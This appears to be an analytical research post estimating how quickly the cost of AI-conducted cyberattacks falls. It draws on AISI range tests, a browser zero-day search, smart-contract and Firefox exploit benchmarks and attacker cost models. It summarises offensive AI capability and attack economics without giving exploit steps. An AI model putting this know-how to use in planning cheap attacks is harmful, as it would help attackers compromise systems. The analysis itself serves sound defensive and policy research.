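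Token prices moved in both directions. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically generated brief on Nvidia's investor call, reports the company's finance chief as saying that token costs have fallen nearly 60% since May. That would be a fall of about 6x a year, but the source is weak and Nvidia has an interest in the claim. At the top of the market, prices rose from $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, to $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

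Chip rents can rise while tokens get cheaper because the cost of a token is the chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in that hour. Better software and smaller models increase the number of tokens. If efficiency improves by 3.2x in a year, as on GPQA Diamond, a fixed level of performance gets 3.2x cheaper if rents stay flat and 1.6x cheaper if they double. It would get more expensive only if rents more than tripled within the year.

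A longer shortage is possible. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10x a year, while the world's capacity to produce them from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4x a year. The demand estimate relies on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, and part of the growth in demand comes from small models that need little computing. Epoch AI still expected tokens from large models to get more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models.

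A shortage would affect agents first, because long inputs take up far more of a chip's time. Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. A hacking agent that re-reads a long history at every step is closer to the second case.

### Subsidies and premium prices

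Some prices may be below cost because investors are covering the losses, and those prices would rise once the money ran out. There is little public evidence either way. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models, and that the Chinese company Moonshot sells access to its open-weight Kimi K2.6 for roughly what it costs to run. If so, neither company loses money on each token, although gross margin excludes the cost of developing the next model. Providers could still lose money on flat-rate subscriptions that customers use heavily.

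The end of a subsidy would raise the price level once, without necessarily changing the rate of decline after that. If a price jumps by a factor *k* and then resumes falling by a factor *f* each year, every later date in the projection moves back by:

delay in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *f*

A doubling in price sets a tenfold annual decline back by 3.6 months and a fivefold decline by 5.2 months. The effect is more limited for an open-weight model, because anyone can rent chips and run it without the subsidised service. The larger subsidy for such a model is its training, which the developer has already paid for. Investors could refuse to fund the next free model, but the models already released would remain available.

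High margins have a similar one-off effect in the other direction. A company with a 50% gross margin can halve its price before it loses money on each sale. If competition cut prices by 2.5x a year, as it did on AIME, that margin would be gone in about nine months. Gundlach and colleagues point out in their earlier post that price cuts from competition stop once prices reach the competitive level, whereas technical progress can continue.

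The price premium for reasoning models can be large and brief. Du records that o1 cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024 and that DeepSeek's R1 launched at $0.55 in early 2025, 96% less. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, since no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to provide. That assumes DeepSeek was making a profit, which Du doesn't show. By the second quarter of 2025, the typical reasoning model in Du's data again cost 23 times as much as other models.

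Du also finds that flagship prices show little downward trend. This is partly because a model counts as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so any model whose price drops to $5 or less leaves the group. Still, high prices for the newest models fit the early premium that Roodman and Bye describe.

### How small can a capable model get?

Denain thinks there is probably a size below which a model cannot be a capable general agent, however well its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do unusually well on benchmarks, so measured price declines may overstate how far the price of their abilities has fallen in practice. Hacking tasks may expose this brittleness more than exam questions do, because an agent has to recover from surprises over many steps.

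Nobody has established where the limit lies. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, open-weight models that use all their parameters for every token stopped improving at about 60% on GPQA Diamond, while mixture-of-experts models went higher. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer and had other advantages, so the comparison doesn't prove that the older design had reached its limit. Each level of performance would also have its own limit. Old, easy capabilities would reach theirs first, while the price of a capability that only the largest models have today would still have a long way to fall.

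### Which causes can last?

Efficiency gains are the most durable. They can slow down, but developers will still know how to build cheaper models, and nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Computing should also keep getting cheaper over several years, in bursts as new chips arrive, though a shortage can cancel the benefit for a year or more. Competition may not lower prices much further once several open-weight hosts offer a capability. Price falls that come from lower chip rents or subsidies are the most likely to reverse.

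With the effect of competition removed, the open-weight figures show a decline of 4.6x to 4.7x a year, almost exactly the 4.7x that Roodman and Bye measured for levels of performance two years after models first reached them. The match may be coincidental, since the estimates use different benchmarks and periods, but it fits the idea that profit margins and wasteful first attempts disappear early and leave the slower technical trend. If computing also stopped getting cheaper, efficiency gains alone would produce a decline of a little over 3x a year. A decline of 10x or more a year could continue past the first year or two only if efficiency improved much faster than Gundlach and colleagues measured.

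## Has the cost of the same cyber task fallen as fast?

The general estimates that costs fall 5x to 13x a year come from exams, programming problems and games. To test whether they hold for hacking, someone would have to run a fixed set of cyber tasks every few months with whichever model was cheapest at the time, and include the cost of failed attempts. Nobody seems to have published such a series. Most of the available evidence comes from comparisons between two models a few months apart.

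### Two pairs of models on AISI's narrow tasks

In July 2026, AISI paired open-weight and closed models that had similar overall scores on 70 of its narrow cyber tasks. It then compared their costs on the tasks that both models in a pair had solved every time, where the cost per attempt is also the cost per success.

In the first pair, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI released four months later, cost $6.12. In the second, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. If C₁ and C₂ are the earlier and later costs and *m* is the number of months between them, the annual decline factor is:

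*f* = (C₁ ÷ C₂)^(12/*m*)

In the first pair, the cost fell 2.5-fold in four months, or about 15x a year. In the second, it fell 45-fold in five months, or about 9,000x a year. These annual rates differ by a factor of 600, even though both come from the same institute and task suite.

The 9,000x figure is useless as a forecast. It implies that a task costing 28 cents with V4-Pro would cost 0.003 cents a year later. At the price AISI gives for V4-Pro's longer runs, that would buy about 2,600 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words, for the entire hacking task. The figure is also very sensitive to the length of the gap between the two models. With the same costs, a gap of four and a half months would give about 25,000x a year, and a gap of five and a half months would give 4,000x.

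The choice of models matters even more. The cheapest-model method requires the lowest price available at each date, but AISI started from Anthropic's Opus models, which may not have been the cheapest way to solve these tasks. For instance, GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as Opus 4.6, but AISI gives no cost for it. If a cheaper model could already solve the same tasks in November 2025, part of the 45-fold fall in cost had happened before the period began.

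AISI also used the developers' advertised prices for the open-weight models, although it ran them through other providers, and it warns that real costs may vary. Kassianik and colleagues priced V4-Pro at the average of three providers on OpenRouter, and found that it cost about a fifth more per solved Cybench exercise than Opus 4.8. The two tests used different exercises, spending caps and versions of Opus, so the second isn't a direct check on the first. But because the 45-fold price advantage disappeared under another setup, it is a poor basis for a trend.

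The bills are also puzzlingly large. AISI's runs on its cyber ranges cost about 85 cents per million tokens with either Opus model. At that price, an attempt capped at 2.5 million tokens, the limit in AISI's main comparison, should cost about $2. The $15.17 may cover several attempts, a larger token budget or runs that used the cache less. The ratio within each pair should still hold if AISI treated both models alike.

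### "The Last Ones"

AISI has also tested several models on its simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that it tested completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10. If the price per token and the number of tokens per attempt stayed the same, the cost per success halved within about a month.

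Ten attempts per version is a small sample. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, and if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of those nine successes about 18% of the time. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before, so there is no earlier cost per success to compare with.

AISI did not publish a cost per success for Mythos Preview, but Bowley estimated one in a blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*. He started from AISI's figure of roughly $80 for the best Opus 4.6 run, which completed 22 of the 32 steps. He multiplied this by five because Mythos cost five times as much per token, then more than doubled the result because the later steps are harder and probably use more tokens. That gave about $880 per run. With three successes in ten runs, he put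 the cost per success at $2,900 to $3,500.

The second adjustment is almost certainly too large, because AISI capped its range runs at 100 million tokens. A full-length Opus 4.6 run cost about $85, so a full-length Mythos run should cost about $425 if it reads a similar share of its tokens from the cache. A run costing Bowley's $880 would have used more than 200 million tokens. If runs cost at most $425, each success cost at most about $1,420 with the first version and $710 with the newer one.

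Bowley concluded that a human expert would be cheaper, at $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours of work. AISI has since estimated the human time at about 20 hours, which raises the cost to between $2,500 and $3,800 at the same hourly rates. With both corrections, the first version of Mythos was already cheaper than a human expert, at least on a network with no defenders.

Models tested later on this range cost less per run but didn't finish it. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5. An attacker could buy more than 350 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Mythos run, but nothing in AISI's results suggests that any of them would finish.

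GLM-5.2 needed about as many tokens as Opus 4.6 to complete the first third of the attack, up to step 11, at a little over half the price per token. The cost of getting that far therefore fell about 1.8-fold in four months, or roughly 6x a year. This estimate compares only two models, and AISI considers its range results weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks because it has so few ranges.

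GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, but AISI gave no cost for those runs. So the rough cost of completing the whole range is known for only one model.

### One browser flaw, tested over several months

The most dramatic figures come from Theori, a security company whose product, Xint, searches software for vulnerabilities. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven generally available models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning V8's maintainers didn't yet know about it, and Theori says it was not in the models' training data. In May 2026, no model could find it. By July, one model could find it for $43, and by September, one could find it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

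A tenfold fall in two months works out at about a millionfold a year, but two months is too short a period to be a good guide to the future price of finding browser flaws.

The dates are also slightly inconsistent. The main text puts the failure in May, but the page's own description says the best model spent 25 hours and $350 without finding the flaw "eight months ago", which would be January, counting back from September. Because the $350 didn't buy a success, it can't serve as an earlier cost per success. If it were treated as one, the fall to $4.24 would be 83-fold, which is about 750x a year over eight months or more than 500,000x a year over four.

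Xint's summary gives no success rates, so the $4.24 could be an average that includes failed runs or the cost of one lucky run. It is also the best result from seven models on one target, and a model may happen to be good at finding one flaw. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to turn it into a working exploit. Theori also has a commercial interest in reporting a low cost, because a company that believes hacking now costs $4 is more likely to pay for a scan.

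The order of events is more informative than the rate. Within months, the flaw went from being out of reach to costing tens of dollars, then a few dollars. That fits Roodman and Bye's finding that costs fall fastest just after models reach a new level.

### Fewer tokens per smart-contract exploit

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. Because the money is visible, researchers can measure how much an exploit would steal by running it on a simulated copy of the blockchain. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues in research programmes run by Anthropic and the training organisation MATS built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025.

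Researchers counted the tokens that four successive Claude models needed per successful exploit on the same set of contracts, all of which were first exploited after the models' training data ended. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, in just under six months, the median fell by 70.2% according to the paper's text, or 65.8% according to a figure caption. The same number of tokens therefore produced 2.9 to 3.4 times as many successful exploits, equivalent to an 8.5- to 11-fold increase per year.

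Xiao and colleagues also describe the decline as 22% per model generation, but the correct rate is about 30%. The 22% figure appears to be the total decline of 65.8% divided by three steps, which ignores compounding. Three successive declines of 22% would leave 47% of the original token count, but only 34% was left.

This is the closest thing to a same-task trend in the cyber literature, because it follows several models on identical targets. It doesn't measure cost per success, because the count leaves out failed runs. The count is also in tokens, which the researchers estimated by dividing the number of characters by four. If the price per token fell between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the cost in dollars fell more steeply than the token count.

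In a separate experiment that included the cost of failed runs, Xiao and colleagues ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. The whole search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. GPT-5 found two exploitable contracts, so each success cost $1,738, and the average exploit would have brought in $1,847. The cost per success is uncertain because it is based on only two finds. A third would have lowered it to $1,159, and missing one would have doubled it.

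Most of that money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. The researchers point out that attackers could lower the cost by choosing targets better, even if AI prices stayed the same.

Later work on the same benchmark doesn't extend the cost series. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested newer Claude models on 12 more recent exploits. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, but the paper reports how much money it would have stolen, not what the runs cost.

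Results on smart contracts also depend heavily on the test set. In the 2025 study, three leading models together exploited 56% of the real incidents that happened after their training data ended. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) gave five agents up to six hours each on 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 runs produced a profitable exploit. On EVMBench, a more curated set of smart-contract tasks, the best agent scored 61.1%. An attempt cost about a dollar or two in one study, but the cost per profitable exploit can't be calculated for *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* because no run produced one.

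### More exploits for the same budget

Some studies hold the budget fixed and count successes. This shows how the success rate changes, and it also gives a rough cost per success if the budget's price is known.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 18 Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. With 3 million tokens per flaw, Opus 4.5 exploited 2, Opus 4.8 exploited 11 and Mythos Preview exploited 14. Between the two Opus models, the number of exploits produced with the same token budget rose 5.5-fold in about seven months. A gain that large can't be repeated on these flaws, because Opus 4.8 already exploits 61% of them and exploiting all 18 would be only 1.6 times as many.

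A stronger model's higher price can also offset most of the savings from its higher success rate. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities in widely used software, gives each model two hours to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks using the intended flaw, 10.5 times as many as the 15 for Opus 4.6. But Mythos costs five times as much per token, so if both models used the same number of tokens, the cost per success fell only about 2.1-fold. When exploits that used other flaws are included, the totals were 226 and 36, and the cost per success fell just 1.3-fold under the same assumption.

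Those averages cover different tasks. Opus 4.6's 15 successes were probably among the easiest, and it may well have remained cheaper than Mythos on those. The gain came from tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't solve in the time allowed, so its cost per success on them was undefined. The gain on previously unsolved tasks is even clearer in ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on 21 of them, and no other model did so on any when every model used the same standard setup.

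CyberScoop similarly reported in August 2026 that the newest models, Mythos and GPT-5.6, were more capable on individual security tasks but could have far higher token costs.

### Large price differences on the same day

Two-model comparisons give such erratic rates partly because models on sale at the same time differ so much in cost.

*CyberChainBench* (2026), another smart-contract benchmark, reports an average cost per case of $0.37 for DeepSeek V4, $4.45 for Opus 4.7 and $14.92 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their exploit scores were 36.6%, 42.3% and 20.2%, respectively. If those scores are read as success rates, the costs per success are about $1, $10.50 and $74. A study that used Gemini as its starting point and DeepSeek as its end point would therefore find a 73-fold fall in cost even though no time had passed.

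*Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes an automated search for flaws in a moderately sized program. One search used about 10 million tokens and cost $150 with Anthropic's Opus or $30 with its smaller Sonnet. Z.AI's GLM 5.1 has a lower token price, listed at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, but it used an average of 27 million tokens to reach the same conclusion, so its total cost was in the same range as Sonnet's.

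Researchers have used the same public Cybench exercises since 2024, so they are a natural place to look for a trend in cost. Kassianik and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of them at $1.16 per solved exercise, the highest success rate in their July 2026 results. They give no costs for earlier generations of models, so their figures provide a baseline for later comparisons but don't show whether the cost has fallen.

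Their costs also seem to be three times too high by the definition of cost per success used here. They tried each of the 39 exercises three times, and they appear to have divided the bill for all 117 attempts by the average number of exercises solved in one round. DeepSeek V4-Pro's total bill of $64.58 is too large for a single round of 39 attempts, because that would average $1.66 per attempt and they stopped each run at $0.75.

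Dividing by all the successes gives a cost of about 39 cents per success for GPT-5.5. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the earlier figures of $1.03 and $1.45 under the lower and higher spending caps become 34 and 48 cents, and the extra solves under the higher cap cost about $1.50 each instead of $4.60. Opus 4.8 cost $1.06 per success, about three times as much as V4 Flash under the lower cap, though their success rates were almost exactly the same, at 76%.

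Refusals can distort the figures further. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest published cost per solved exercise, $0.42, because it refused 106 of 117 attempts and a refusal costs almost nothing. Including that figure in a price series would show a fall that wasn't caused by cheaper AI. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, though the researchers caution that other things may have changed between the two runs.

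These differences make comparisons over short periods very unreliable. If the ratio between two costs measured *m* months apart is wrong by a factor of *k*, the annualised decline is wrong by a factor of *k*^(12/*m*). If the choice of models puts the ratio out by a factor of ten, which is well within the spread in *CyberChainBench*, the annual rate would be wrong by a factor of about 250 over five months, ten over one year, and 2.2 over three years. A better choice of models would therefore help more than a few more months of data.

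### Does 5x to 13x a year fit?

It is safer to compare the measured falls in cost, unadjusted, with the falls the general estimates would predict over the same months.

| Measurement | Interval | Measured fall | Fall expected at 5x to 13x a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks, Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 2.5x | 1.7x to 2.4x | Two models, list prices |
| AISI, narrow tasks, Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | 45x | 2.0x to 2.9x | Depends on DeepSeek's own price |
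| AISI, "The Last Ones" to step 11, Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 1.8x | 1.7x to 2.4x | About a third of the attack |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" completed, two versions of Mythos Preview | About 1 month | 2x | 1.1x to 1.2x | Ten runs each, assumes equal cost per run |
| Xint, one V8 flaw | 2 months | 10x | 1.3x to 1.5x | One target, company selling scans |
| Xiao and colleagues, smart contracts | 6 months | 2.9x to 3.4x | 2.2x to 3.6x | Tokens only, failed runs left out |
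| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox flaws | About 7 months | 5.5x | 2.6x to 4.5x | Success rate only, 18 flaws |
| Cheng and colleagues, ExploitGym | About 2 months | 1.3x to 2.1x | 1.3x to 1.5x | Assumes equal token use, different tasks solved |

None of the measured falls in cost is clearly smaller than the general estimates. The smart-contract result, the partial range result and the lower ExploitGym figure are in line with those estimates. AISI's first pair is just above them, and the rest are higher, two of them by a wide margin.

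The two largest falls deserve the least weight, because the 45x depends on one developer's advertised price and the 10x comes from a single flaw. The table probably also overrepresents large falls, because a company or researcher is more likely to publish a striking drop than an unchanged cost. Irregular's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol was no cheaper per success than GPT-5.5 is a counterexample, although Irregular compared two flagship models from one company rather than the cheapest models available at each date.

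On this evidence, 5x to 13x a year is a reasonable working range for how fast the cost of a cyber task falls, though it is probably too low for the first months after models learn to do the task. A much faster rate, such as Roodman and Bye's 75x for newly reached levels, is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the weakest rows of the table. No comparison here covers a full year, so they don't show whether the cost of an attack keeps falling as fast in its second year, when general AI prices have tended to fall more slowly.

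## Why might an attack get cheaper faster or slower than a benchmark question?

The range of 5x to 13x a year may not apply to attacks. An attack takes many more steps than a benchmark question, and the attacker can usually tell whether it has worked. An attack also involves costs beyond the model bill, and the target's owner can notice it and stop it.

### What improves from one model to the next

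*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested successive models on six sets of tasks, including 71 of AISI's narrow cyber tasks. It measured how many tasks a model could solve at least twice, how many output tokens each of those tasks took, and how reliably the model solved them. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model tested, for a task of average difficulty. The models span April 2025 to April 2026 for the cyber tasks and May 2025 to March 2026 for the rest.

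| Task set | Share of tasks solved | Output tokens per solved task | Success rate on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | +49 points | Fell 4x | +22 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | +25 points | Fell 1.5x | +15 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | +4 points | Fell 1.2x | +10 points |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | +61 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | +19 points | No clear change | +22 points |
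| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +10 points | Fell 2x | No clear change |

Token use fell most on the cyber tasks. On the 27 cyber tasks that every model could solve, it fell less, by 2.5x, but still more than on any other set except perhaps HealthBench. A cost trend based on Humanity's Last Exam would not include this saving. However, reliability rose about as much on that exam as on the cyber tasks, and it rose more on FrontierMath than on either, though the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

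The comparison also favours the cyber tasks because only they included Mythos Preview, their newest model. Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so its lower token use didn't immediately make the tasks cheaper.

A fall in output tokens also doesn't reduce the bill by the same factor. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) measured 60 general agent tasks and found that 99.1% of the tokens were input, of which 94.6% came from the cache. At Fable 5.2's list prices, a million tokens in those proportions cost about 98 cents, of which output accounts for 36 cents. If output alone fell fourfold, the bill would fall by only 28%. If the agent wrote less because it took fewer steps, the saving would be much larger, since it would also re-read its history less often.

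Rising success rates can make a successful attack cheaper even if the cost per attempt stays the same. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Raising that rate to 100% would cut the average cost of a success by only another 27%.

Long attacks have more room for this kind of gain. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to do several in sequence. If an attack has 32 steps and the model completes each one 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 19% of the time (0.95³²). If the model completes each step 98% of the time, the attack succeeds 52% of the time, which cuts the cost per success by a factor of 2.7. Real agents can recover from some failed steps, so the effect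 is probably weaker, but a small improvement on short tasks can still produce a large one on a long attack.

### Knowing when an attempt has worked

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, where a model can't check its work this way, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

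McFadyen and colleagues tested the value of feedback by letting models answer the same question repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra answers added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each one was correct, but 9.3 points when they didn't. Repeated attempts may therefore help an attacker more than an exam candidate, who has to choose one answer, because an attacker needs only one attempt to work and can often see which one did.

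Cheap, unreliable models are more useful for attacks than for benchmarks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that as models get cheaper to use, attacks remain profitable even at low success rates, because attackers can make a huge number of attempts. A price trend for a fixed benchmark score excludes these models because they score too low.

The size of the advantage is unknown, because in all of McFadyen and colleagues' cyber runs, the software signalled when the model had succeeded. On TerminalBench, which also involves running commands, this feedback made no significant difference to how often models eventually succeeded. A real target may also give less clear signals than a test exercise.

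### What a price cut buys

On AISI's cyber tasks, success rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points:

success rate = *a* + *b* × log₂(token budget)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. After a 13-fold price cut, the money that paid for 2 million tokens would pay for 26 million. That is 3.7 doublings (log₂ 13), which would add 20 points and raise the success rate from 5% to 25%.

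Running longer attempts isn't necessarily the cheapest way to use the price cut. Suppose every attempt uses its whole budget, and before the cut a 2-million-token attempt costs $1 and a success costs $20 on average. After the cut, a 26-million-token attempt costs $1 and a success at that length costs $4 on average. But 2-million-token attempts now cost less than 8 cents each, so an attacker who sticks with them pays an average of only $1.54 per success.

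Longer attempts are worth paying for when short ones never work. In AISI's July study, models solved about 8% of the narrow tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed up to 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on the cyber tasks, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

Success on an individual task changes much more sharply with the token budget than the smooth average does. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens needed to solve any one task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. A task therefore goes from rarely solved to usually solved over a narrow range of budgets, and the average rises smoothly because this range differs from task to task. If an attack needs 20 million tokens, a thousand attempts of 2 million each may all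 fail.

For a fixed attack and a fixed model, a 13-fold cut in token prices therefore makes a success exactly 13 times cheaper, because the token budget at the bottom of the U-shaped cost curve stays the same. The cost falls faster than token prices only if newer models also need fewer tokens per success.

There is good evidence that newer models gain more from large token budgets. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that of the best available models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Over the past year, the trend in the best models' horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

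Other work finds limits to what a bigger budget can do. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that agents gain quickly at first on open-ended tasks, but that a long run eventually does worse than separate fresh attempts using the same number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla found that, in every release period, performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. An attacker could keep using the older model for those tasks as long as it remained available.

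### Longer attacks need more tokens

AISI's July study also compared token use with human working time on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks of its own. For each task, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. The results follow a power law:

tokens = *k* × (human working time)^α

Here *k* is a constant and the exponent α is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a task takes a person twice as long, it needs 1.6 times as many tokens when α is 0.7 and twice as many when α is 1.0. A task that takes a person a 40-hour week would need 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

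In AISI's own examples, token use rises much more steeply with task length. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week of work takes billions. Taken literally, these figures imply that a week of work takes about 1,000 times as many tokens as an hour. They fit the exponent only if an hour of work takes at least 25 million tokens.

The time horizons also suggest a steeper relationship between task length and budget. A 20-fold increase in budget lengthened the tasks by a factor of only six or seven, which implies an exponent of about 1.5 to 1.7. The two results can differ because the power law uses the luckiest run on each task, while the time horizons require 80% reliability. An attacker also pays for failed runs, so the power law probably underestimates the cost of long attacks. At an exponent of 1.5, a week of work would need about 250 times as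 many tokens as an hour of work.

A longer attack costs more, but its cost can fall just as fast. If costs fall 13x a year, an attack that needs 13 times as many tokens reaches any given price one year later. The delay is 1.4 years for an attack that needs 40 times as many tokens, and 2.2 years for one that needs 250 times as many. A week-long operation would therefore reach a given price between one and just over two years after an hour-long one, assuming that models can do both and succeed equally often.

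The decline in cost could slow if an attack needs some minimum number of tokens. AISI thinks current agents probably do face such a minimum, because the pattern holds even for the most economical runs, but it says the minimum may fall as models improve. Once models got close to it, further savings would have to come from lower token prices.

The power law is also relevant to Ord's question of whether agents' costs rise as fast as the length of the tasks they can do. On the most economical runs, token use rises no faster than the time a human would need, so a long attack is no more expensive relative to human labour than a short one. If the exponent were 1.5, the long attack would be more expensive relative to human labour.

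Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says a real operation can take an expert weeks or months, and *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says sophisticated attacks take thousands of hours of labour. A 2,000-hour operation would be 100 times as long as "The Last Ones", which no model completed with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under the power law, the minimum budget for the operation would be 750 million to 3 billion tokens, or about $640 to $2,550 at the 85 cents per million that AISI paid for Opus. An exponent of 1.5 would raise that to 30 billion tokens and $25,500. These figures are very speculative, since the longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes a person 12 hours.

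### Costs outside the model bill

METR (2026) recommends that cost measurements include everything spent on a task, not just model use or human time, but cyber tests rarely do this. For example, Kassianik and colleagues leave out servers, storage and the time people spend reviewing results.

These costs don't fall with the price of tokens. If *I* is the model bill today and *N* is everything else, the total after *t* years is:

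total cost = *I* ÷ *f*ᵗ + *N*

Suppose an attack costs $500, of which $300 is model use and $200 is other expenses that stay fixed. If model use becomes 13 times cheaper in a year, the model bill falls to $23 and the total to $223, so the whole attack becomes only 2.2 times cheaper. A second year at the same rate brings the total down to $202, and it can't fall below $200.

| Model use as a share of today's cost | Total fall after one year at 13x | After two years | Limit |
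|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11.6x | 63x | 100x |
| 90% | 5.9x | 9.5x | 10x |
| 60% | 2.2x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| 30% | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.4x |

The 60% share is an assumption. Nobody seems to have published a measured split for a real attack, and the table shows how much the results depend on this share.

Infrastructure may be a small part of an attack's total cost, because an attacker can spread the cost of a server over many targets. The cost of paid data is harder to spread. In the defensive half of their study, Kassianik and colleagues counted $1.29 for each purchase of a website's past ownership records. That is more than three times the average of 36 cents per attempt for GPT-5.5 on the offensive exercises.

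Human supervision can cost more than the model. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave a set of security exercises to Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. It solved each one in under an hour, and the model cost less than $20 for the whole set. A person had to step in only occasionally, when a process got stuck. At $125 an hour, the low end of Bowley's rates for a human expert, ten minutes of supervision would cost about $21.

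But the study also shows that supervision can shrink quickly. In RAND's earlier experiment with the same exercises, people had up to eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots, and almost none of them solved the harder ones. By April 2026, someone with no security training could have solved them by installing Claude Code. If the human share falls this quickly, treating *N* as fixed overstates the attacker's cost, and the total cost could fall faster than the price of tokens.

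Human supervision may still be worthwhile on more realistic systems. When AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems in 2026, the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results.

### Getting caught, and targets that change

A failed exam answer costs only the tokens, but a failed attack can alert the target. During AISI's exercise on its own systems, its monitoring flagged repeated suspicious requests and unexpected traffic. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each failure gets the attacker shut out with probability *d*, the chance of ever succeeding is:

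*s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure has a 20% chance of getting the attacker shut out, the attacker gets in only 21% of the time, even if tokens are free. A model that succeeds on half its attempts would raise this to 83%. Against a monitored target, better models therefore help an attacker much more than cheaper ones do. Detection matters less to a criminal with thousands of similar targets, who can move on to the next one.

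Targets also get patched while attacks get cheaper. At 13x a year, the cost of exploiting a particular flaw falls by only 19% in a month, so if the owner installs the patch within that time, attackers gain little by waiting for a lower price. Once the flaw is patched, the cost of that exact attack no longer matters, although finding and exploiting similar flaws continues to get cheaper. Falling prices do the most harm where systems stay unpatched for years. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices will soon be able to exploit many such systems, if they cannot already.

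*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses an economic model to work out how a defender should react to cheap attacks. When attacks cost least, the defender's best strategy is to put all additional money into faster response. Compared with a defender who can't speed up repairs, this cuts the expected time that a system stays compromised by 62% and the defender's total cost by 38%. Faster repair also gives the attacker less reason to invest. These results are calculated from chosen parameters rather than measured, but they show how a defender's response could offset part of a fall in attack costs.

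### What the test ranges leave out

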